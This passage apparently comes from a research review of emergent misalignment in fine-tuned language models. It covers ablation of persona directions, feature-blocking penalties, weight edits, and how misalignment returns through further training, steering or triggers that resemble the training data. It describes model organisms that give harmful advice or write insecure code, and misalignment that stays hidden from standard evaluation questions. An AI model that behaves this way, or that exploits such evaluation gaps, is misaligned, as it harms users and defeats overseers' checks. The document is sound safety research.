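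Measuring a trained model organism's narrow behaviour before and after ablation would test the explanation directly. If the explanation is right, the organism trained on medical advice should give much less bad medical advice after ablation, while the fully fine-tuned code model should still write insecure code. The fairest test would be to check the advice or code itself, since a general alignment score would repeat the problem in Nadaf's experiment.

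### Misalignment near the training data

Narrow and broad harm may differ only in degree. Li and colleagues found that fine-tuned models misbehave more the more closely a prompt resembles their training data.

They sampled 2,000 user prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, and kept the 822 that a small model answered harmfully when instructed to be evil. They then ran each original model on the prompts in the fine-tuning data and averaged the activations at one layer to get a centroid μ. For a new prompt with activation h at its final token, the distance from the training data is

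d = 1 − (h·μ) / (‖h‖ ‖μ‖)

which is zero when h and μ point the same way. After fine-tuning, GPT-5.4 scored each model's answers for evilness from 0 to 100. Li and colleagues sorted the prompts by distance, put them into bins of up to 20 and averaged the scores in each bin.

Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the mean Spearman correlation between distance and evilness was −0.73. (A Spearman correlation compares rankings, and −1 would mean evilness always fell as distance increased.) The correlation was only −0.07 for the original models, so nearby prompts don't elicit more harmful answers from every model. In a further comparison using all 2,000 prompts, the correlation averaged −0.75 for four models trained on insecure code and −0.08 for the same models when a system prompt instructed them to be evil.

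Binning makes the relationship look stronger than it is for single prompts. If the relationship is linear and prompts vary independently around it, a correlation of −0.73 across bins of 20 prompts corresponds to only about −0.23 across individual prompts. Distance would then explain about 5% of the variation between prompts. Li and colleagues report the layer with the strongest correlation for each model, which also makes the relationship look stronger, though the correlation was negative at many other layers too.

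Distance partly reflects a prompt's form as well as its topic. Open-ended prompts tended to lie closer to the three advice datasets, and they give a model more opportunity to say something harmful. Open-endedness can't explain the result for insecure code, where it had no such relationship with distance. Distance did not predict the effect of rewording. When Li and colleagues paraphrased the eight standard questions or added random tokens to them, evilness often changed substantially, but its correlation with distance was between −0.23 and 0.07.

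In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) measured how fine-tuning shifts activations by subtracting each prompt's activation before fine-tuning from its activation afterwards. They found the main directions of these shifts for the training prompts, then used those directions to reconstruct the shifts for unrelated evaluation prompts.

Shifts rebuilt from 128 directions and the average training shift had cosines of about 0.7 to 0.9 with the real shifts, compared with about 0.16 for a random 128-dimensional subspace of a 5,120-dimensional space. Fine-tuning therefore shifts the model's activations on unrelated prompts in much the same way as on the training prompts, and along many directions. Some of these directions may carry style or format instead of harm, so an ablation might not need to remove all 128.

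The shifts were easier to rebuild for some evaluation prompts than for others, and the original model's activations largely predicted which. Zhang and colleagues measured how much of each prompt's activation lay along the main directions of the training prompts' activations. At layer 32 of 64, this overlap explained 84% of the variation in how well the shifts could be rebuilt, compared with 3% for overlap with random directions. At the last layer, it explained 26%.

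The experiment covered three combinations of model, training data and evaluation set, all using Qwen models fine-tuned with LoRA, and examined one layer at a time. It predicted how activations shift, not how harmful the answers become. In a separate analysis that used many directions instead of a single distance, activations from before fine-tuning predicted 20 to 50% of the variation in alignment scores between questions.

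Residual misalignment should cluster near the training topic, but this is an inference, because Li and colleagues did not break down their ablation results by distance from the training data, and Zhang and colleagues did not ablate a persona direction. The simplest argument for it is that if ablation cuts every misalignment rate by the same fraction, the questions with the highest rates before ablation will also have the highest rates afterwards. For example, if the rate is 40% on nearby questions and 10% on distant ones, halving both leaves 20% and 5%, so most of the remaining misalignment is still close to the training topic.

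The ablation may not act so evenly. It could reduce the nearby rate from 40% to 5% and leave the distant rate at 10%, if harmful answers to nearby questions depend more on the persona direction. Or it could reduce the nearby rate only to 30% and the distant rate to 1%, if other mechanisms, such as the narrow behaviour itself, also produce harmful answers to nearby questions.

Researchers would test this on one organism with a large set of prompts at different distances from the training topic, including unused prompts from the topic itself. They would measure each prompt's distance in the original model, at a layer chosen in advance. They would then judge the organism's answers with no ablation, with its own persona direction ablated and with a random direction ablated. The rate of misaligned answers that remains in each distance band after ablating the persona direction would show whether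 the misalignment clusters near the training topic. Dividing that rate by the rate without ablation would show whether the ablation works less well there.

### Questions an evaluation should add

The eight standard questions can't detect most narrow harm, because none of them is about code, medicines or investments. An ablated medical model organism could give dangerous advice to every patient and still have a misalignment rate of zero on these questions. If 5% of the questions its users asked were medical and it gave harmful answers to 90% of those, 4.5% of all its answers would be harmful.

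The 48 preregistered questions do include medical advice and vulnerable users, but a medical organism's narrow behaviour would then count towards the broad misalignment rate. This would make it hard to recognise an ablation that affected only the narrow behaviour or only the broad misalignment.

A general alignment judge may also miss narrow harm even when the question is good. One answer in the medical training data, which Li and colleagues reproduce, tells a prospective blood donor that starting an exercise routine or taking any dietary supplement disqualifies them for at least six months. The answer is polite, coherent and cautious, so a judge would have to know the rules on blood donation to mark it down. Insecure code is even harder to spot from an answer's tone.

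A fuller evaluation of a medical organism could include these questions:

| Questions | Example | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Unused questions on the training topic | Can I take these two medicines together? | Medical accuracy and harm |
| Questions on nearby topics | Is it safe to fast before a marathon? | Accuracy and harm, by distance from the training data |
| Open questions | What is your wish? | Alignment, and whether the answer turns to medicine |
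| Unrelated questions in the training format | How should I deal with a difficult landlord? | Alignment |
| Unrelated questions in another format | Write a function that deletes old files | Alignment and code security |

Researchers should report each row separately, before and after ablation. They also need a control model trained on good data from the same field. Without one, the insecure code that Drake and Eberstadt found in their secure-code model would have looked like a product of harmful training.

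The narrow questions need enough scorable answers too. In Nadaf's extreme-sports experiment, adherence under the projection was 0.000, but this was based on only five scorable answers. With no bad answers among five, the true rate could still be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence. With none among 60 independent answers, the upper limit would be below 5%.

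## How suppressed misalignment returns

Ablation leaves the weights unchanged, so a model organism could pass all of these tests while an ablation is running and misbehave as soon as someone turns the ablation off. The effects of methods that change the weights should last longer, but misalignment has returned after several of them. Further training, a vector added to the activations, or a change in the prompt can bring it back.

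### Blocking features during fine-tuning

The most detailed case is Ustaomeroglu and Qu's *BLOCK-EM*. Their method fine-tunes a model on harmful data but penalises changes to 20 sparse autoencoder features. Most of the experiments used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and applied the penalty at layer 20 of 32.

They chose the features using 44 prompts that tend to draw out misbehaviour and a model organism trained on bad financial advice. The steering tests described earlier cut the 500 starting features to at most 80 candidates.

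For each candidate feature, Ustaomeroglu and Qu found the strongest steering that kept incoherent answers at 10% or less, and measured its effect at that strength. To qualify, a feature had to cause some misalignment in the original model and remove some from the model organism. They then kept the 20 qualifying features that removed the most misalignment.

Ranking features by how well removing them reduces misalignment seems sensible, because a feature that can cause misalignment may not help stop it. Vetter and colleagues found that the features that most strongly induced misalignment in Qwen and Gemma 2 failed to re-align misaligned models across subjects. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu ranked their early candidates only by how well they induced misalignment, the features they selected also performed poorly.

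During fine-tuning, a frozen copy of the original model reads the same training text. Write zₖ for the activity of feature k in the model being trained and zₖ⁰ for its activity in the frozen copy. K⁺ contains the features that had strengthened in the organism, and K⁻ those that had weakened. The penalty at each token is

Σ_{k in K⁺} max(0, zₖ − zₖ⁰)² + Σ_{k in K⁻} max(0, zₖ⁰ − zₖ)²

Its average over the tokens of the training answers is L_block, and training minimises

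L = L_SFT + λL_block

where L_SFT is the ordinary fine-tuning loss and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

The penalty applies only when a feature's activity changes in one direction. Suppose a feature in K⁺ has an activity of 2 in the frozen copy. If fine-tuning raises it to 5, the penalty is 3² = 9, but if it falls to 1, the penalty is zero. The choice of direction matters, since randomly swapping features between K⁺ and K⁻ made the method much less effective.

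Ustaomeroglu and Qu tested the models on 29 prompts that they had not used to choose the features. Two judge models graded each answer's misalignment from 1 to 5, and a grade of 4 or 5 counted as misaligned. After ordinary training on bad financial advice, 40% of answers were misaligned. The rate fell to 21% with λ at 1,000 and to 2.8% with λ at 100,000, although 12% of answers were incoherent at the higher setting.

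The same 20 features also worked for other training data, including bad health, legal and career advice. With λ at 13,000, misalignment fell by 93% on average across six datasets, and the share of incoherent answers rose by 2.72 percentage points. Performance on the trained task fell by a relative 4.14%, so a model that had given bad advice 80% of the time would still give it about 77% of the time. The judges graded how wrong the advice was, separately from general alignment, so this is better evidence than Nadaf's adherence score that the narrow behaviour survived.

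### The return over further epochs

Those results come from one epoch, a single pass through the training data. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained for longer, misalignment gradually returned, even under strong penalties. With λ at 3,000, about 32% of answers were misaligned after two epochs. Ordinary training had produced 40% after one epoch, though the longer runs used a different learning-rate schedule.

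The penalty stayed near zero throughout, so the model had not simply pushed the blocked features past their limits on the training data. *BLOCK-EM* considers three explanations:

- **Drifting features.** Training may have changed what the 20 features do, so that blocking them no longer blocked misalignment.
- **Incomplete coverage.** Layer 20 may contain other directions that can cause misalignment.
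- **Bypass in later layers.** Layers 21 to 32, which the penalty doesn't constrain, may have learned to produce misalignment from a harmless-looking layer 20.

The evidence against drift is fairly weak. The autoencoder still reconstructed layer-20 activations accurately after two epochs, which suggests its dictionary still suited the model. But good reconstruction doesn't show that each feature still has the same effect on behaviour.

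To test for a bypass, Ustaomeroglu and Qu froze layers 21 to 32 and repeated the longer training. Misalignment still returned, so its return doesn't require changes in those layers, though they may contribute when they are free to change. In the one-epoch experiments, a strong penalty with those layers frozen cut misalignment from 38% to 3% with almost no loss of coherence, a better result than training the whole model.

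They also used activation patching, which copies activations from one model into another as it runs. In the model whose misalignment had returned, they replaced the layer-20 activation at every generated token with the original model's activation for the same text. None of the answers were then misaligned or incoherent, and 2% were refusals. The later layers kept their fine-tuned weights, so they could not produce the misalignment without something in the fine-tuned model's own layer-20 activations.

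A weaker version of the test patched only the prompt tokens, one layer at a time. Patching layers before the 20th reduced misalignment more than patching later ones. Both results place the cause at or before layer 20, but patching replaces the entire activation, so neither shows which directions are responsible.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu repeated their selection procedure on the model whose misalignment had returned and found another 20 features at layer 20 that could control it. They scored each feature by adding the misalignment it induced in the original model to the misalignment it removed from the misaligned one. The new features averaged 14 percentage points, compared with 24 for the original set, so they had a real but weaker effect.

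Blocking new features as well as old ones kept misalignment consistently lower over further epochs. This supports the explanation that the original set missed some relevant features, but the enlarged set was also five times as large, with 100 features instead of 20. In the one-epoch experiments, larger sets generally reduced misalignment more, regardless of where the features came from. Adding 80 features chosen without reference to the returned misalignment would separate the effect of blocking the new route from the effect of a larger penalty.

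Incomplete coverage is the best supported of the three explanations. But the penalty applies only to the training answers, so a near-zero value doesn't rule out that the original 20 features stay in place on financial text and change on unrelated questions. Measuring their activity on the 29 test prompts would show whether this happens.

A penalty on one set of features seems easier to get around than a projection. Nadaf's projection during fine-tuning, described earlier, still worked after a second epoch. But that experiment used a different model and acted at three layers instead of one, and a second epoch is a short test. Nadaf notes that a penalty on a trait's direction failed similarly for Chen and colleagues (2025), because the model learned the same trait through other directions.

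### Editing the weights afterwards

A developer might try to remove the persona from the weights after training instead of intervening during training. Nadaf tried three such edits on Qwen2.5-14B, and all failed.

The edits act on the two matrices in each layer that write to the residual stream. If the columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the persona subspace, the edit replaces each such matrix W with

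W ← (I − UUᵀ)W

After this edit, W's output has no component in the subspace. Ablation applies the same projection to activations, but here the projection permanently changes the weights of only the edited matrices.

One edit removed the persona component from the weight changes of the three published advice organisms. That component was only 0.3% of the total change, and removing it did not reduce broad misalignment. Removing a random component of the same size deleted just as much of the weight change. Where the edit had a clear effect, it weakened the narrow behaviour more than the broad misalignment.

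In another edit, Nadaf tried to separate a lasting disposition to be misaligned from the ability to portray a bad character when asked. Nadaf found a direction for each in the original model, removed the overlap, and projected out what was left of the disposition direction. If the two were separable in this way, the preference for misaligned answers should have fallen much more than the ability to portray villains. The preference fell by 0.23 nats and the measure of portrayal by 0.46. The difference was not statistically significant, and Nadaf considers this the least powerful of the three tests.

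To test directly whether the third edit had removed the persona, Nadaf edited the original model, which had never had harmful training, so that six matrices at layers 18, 24 and 30 could no longer write to the persona subspace. Nadaf then added the persona direction to the activations at increasing strengths and recorded the lowest strength at which the model's preference for misaligned answers clearly rose.

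The edited model responded at a dose of 0.15, the same as the unedited model, and its preference then rose about 1.2 times as steeply. A random direction never produced this effect. If the edit had removed the model's capacity for the persona, the edited model should have needed a higher dose. When Nadaf extracted the persona subspace again from the edited model, about 97% of it lay inside the space the edit was meant to clear.

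The model has 96 matrices that write to the residual stream, two in each of its 48 layers. The edit changed six of them, and the other 90 could still write the persona. Nadaf describes the subspace as having re-formed, but no training took place after the edit, so the model could not have relearned it.

The injection test is also hard for this kind of edit to pass, because it adds the persona direction directly to the residual stream, bypassing the edited matrices. An edit that stopped a model from producing the persona by itself could still fail, since later layers would respond to the injected vector as before. The 97% is stronger evidence against this edit because it shows that the model still produces the persona representation from ordinary text.

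Nadaf cautions that all three failed edits used the same basis. Each removed the direction in the matrices' outputs that corresponded to a direction found in the activations, on the assumption that this was the right one to remove. But fine-tuning can write something else that later layers turn into the persona, as the rank-one adapter showed. Nadaf found that fine-tuning's changes were about a hundred times more concentrated in a different weight subspace, built from the organisms' own weight changes, but did not try editing that subspace after training.

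Nadaf also measured the probabilities of fixed answers rather than sampling new answers from the edited models, so how often those models misbehave is unknown. The results of the three edits are good evidence against one simple way of removing a persona, but a better-chosen edit might still work.

### When steering away backfires

Pushing a model away from its persona direction during training can make misalignment worse. Drake and Eberstadt fully fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on bad medical advice while subtracting a multiple of the persona direction from its activations. Averaged over three seeds, broad misalignment rose from 24.2% without this steering to 49.7% with it. With weaker steering, tested on one seed, it was 37.8%.

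Steering along random directions of the same size gave rates of 15.5 to 19.4%, below the rate without steering. The rise is therefore specific to the persona direction and isn't a general effect of disturbing the model during training.

Drake and Eberstadt's explanation is that the model learns to compensate for the steering during training. Suppose the bad advice is easiest to predict when activations have a component of 3 along the persona direction. If steering subtracts 4 from every activation, the model has to learn to write 7 to end up with 3. When the steering is removed, the component is 7, and the persona is much stronger than ordinary training would have made it.

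Projection sets the component along the persona direction to zero whether the model writes 3 or 7, so it gives the model no incentive to write more. The same reasoning suggests that adding the persona direction during training should help, because the model then has less need to write it. Chen and colleagues use this method, called preventative steering, to stop models acquiring unwanted traits.

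Drake and Eberstadt instead take the reversal as evidence that removing a persona direction works when the harm in the training data is hidden, as in insecure code, but can backfire when it is open, as in bad medical advice. Their experiments can't separate the two explanations because several conditions changed at once. They used projection with LoRA and insecure code in a 32-billion-parameter model, and subtraction with full fine-tuning and medical advice in a 7-billion-parameter one.

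Nadaf's results support the explanation based on the operation. Projection prevented misalignment in models trained on openly bad financial and sports advice, so open harm doesn't always make removal backfire. However, those models were trained with LoRA, and full fine-tuning might get around a projection that LoRA can't. Projecting the direction out while fully fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter model on medical advice would test this directly.

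### Misalignment behind triggers

Some fixes remove misalignment on the standard questions but not on other prompts. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński and colleagues studied three common fixes: mixing harmless examples into the harmful data, training on harmless examples afterwards, and inoculation prompting. Inoculation prompting adds an instruction to the training data that asks for the bad behaviour or makes it acceptable, so that training is less likely to give the model a bad character in general.

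All three fixes reduced or eliminated misalignment on ordinary questions, but it reappeared when prompts resembled the training data. The misaligned answers went beyond the narrow behaviour the models were trained on, as in ordinary emergent misalignment.

Mixing harmless chat examples into insecure-code training data hid much of the misalignment. GPT-4o models trained on these mixtures, with up to 90% insecure code, gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4% of the time. When a system prompt asked for answers in a code-like format, models trained on 20% insecure code gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time.

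Later training on harmless data did better, and it removed nearly all the triggered misalignment as well. After 10,000 harmless examples, GPT-4o models that had been trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers only 0.41% of the time in the code-like format. This was about ten times the rate without that format, but the misaligned answers came from two of the eight questions.

After inoculation, harmless instructions could trigger misalignment if they resembled the one used in training. Even an instruction with the opposite meaning sometimes did so. Drake and Eberstadt found that inoculation reduced misalignment from 4.75% to 0.0% in a model trained on insecure code, but the standard questions can't show whether that model would still misbehave in a context closer to its training.

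The security-course control from the original work on emergent misalignment has the same weakness. GPT-4.1 trained on that data showed almost no misalignment on ordinary questions but averaged 7.1% misalignment when the questions had a similar educational framing. The equivalent GPT-4o models reached only 0.3%, so the effect depends on the model.

None of these experiments ablated a persona direction. Ablation might work better because it can remain active regardless of the prompt. But researchers usually find the direction from answers to ordinary questions, so if a trigger produces misalignment along another direction, the ablation would miss it. In a test that used only one dose, Nadaf gave the edited model from the re-injection experiment an inoculation-style prompt, and the model's preference for misaligned answers again rose above the threshold.

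### Repeated misalignment and realignment

*An Emergent Mirage* (July 2026) tested whether repairing a misaligned model with a short course of good data also protects it against more bad data. It trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on bad financial advice, then good advice, then bad advice again. Each question in the data had a risky answer and a safe one.

Initially, about 40 good examples greatly reduced misalignment, and the model then stayed aligned through the second round of bad advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched their lengths, the second round of bad advice made the model misaligned again. They saw similar trends with medical advice.

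The apparent immunity therefore depended on a superficial property of the data. Longer answers could have caused this in several ways, such as by giving the model more text to learn from in each good example, and the experiment doesn't identify which. Nadaf points out that the mismatch was in the safe answers written for this study, so it doesn't cast doubt on the original finding that bad advice causes misalignment.

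Training on bad advice made the original model misaligned even though it started out aligned, and a perfectly repaired model should be just as vulnerable. A second misalignment therefore doesn't prove that any of the first remained after the repair. If some did remain, the repaired model would need fewer bad examples than the original to reach the same rate of misalignment.

### What a test of removal must include

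A method suppresses misalignment if the model stops misbehaving under the conditions tested but keeps whatever caused the misbehaviour. It removes the cause if the misbehaviour is no easier to bring back than it would be to produce in a model that never had the harmful training. Either outcome can produce a low misalignment rate on ordinary questions.

Nadaf argues that a claimed fix should have to pass a test that distinguishes the two, and proposes re-injection for this purpose. Re-injection covers only one way for misalignment to return, and the other experiments suggest several more checks:

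| Test of the treated model | Comparison | Sign that the cause remains |
|---|---|---|
| Ask unrelated questions in contexts that resemble the training data | Original model, same contexts | More misaligned answers |
| Search again for features or directions that control misalignment | Same search on the original model | New directions whose removal reduces misalignment |
| Inject the persona direction at increasing doses | Original model and untreated organism | Misalignment at a lower dose than in the original |
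| Train on more harmful data | Original model, same data | Misalignment after fewer examples |

Each test should use newly sampled answers and report how many were coherent. The injection test should also include a random direction of equal size for comparison. For a method that works during training, such as a penalty, researchers should also continue the same training for several more epochs, because one epoch was too short to reveal the problem with BLOCK-EM.

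The comparison with the original model matters because the misalignment has two possible causes that an edit could remove, what the harmful training added and the persona itself, which Nadaf found in the model before any harmful training. If an edit only undoes the harmful training, the model should respond to injection as the original does. It should respond less than the original only if the edit removes the persona. Nadaf edited the original model in the re-injection experiment, so the results are a test of removing the persona and can't show whether an edit could undo the training.

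Removing the persona may also be undesirable. In another experiment, Nadaf prevented fine-tuning from changing the weight subspace that the organisms shared. This reduced the preference for misaligned answers by 0.54 nats, compared with 0.15 when a random subspace was protected instead. But it also reduced the model's measured ability to portray a bad character on request from 9.31 to 3.50, while the score with the random subspace protected was 9.56. A model that can no longer represent a villain might pass every test in the table, but it would be worse at writing fiction.
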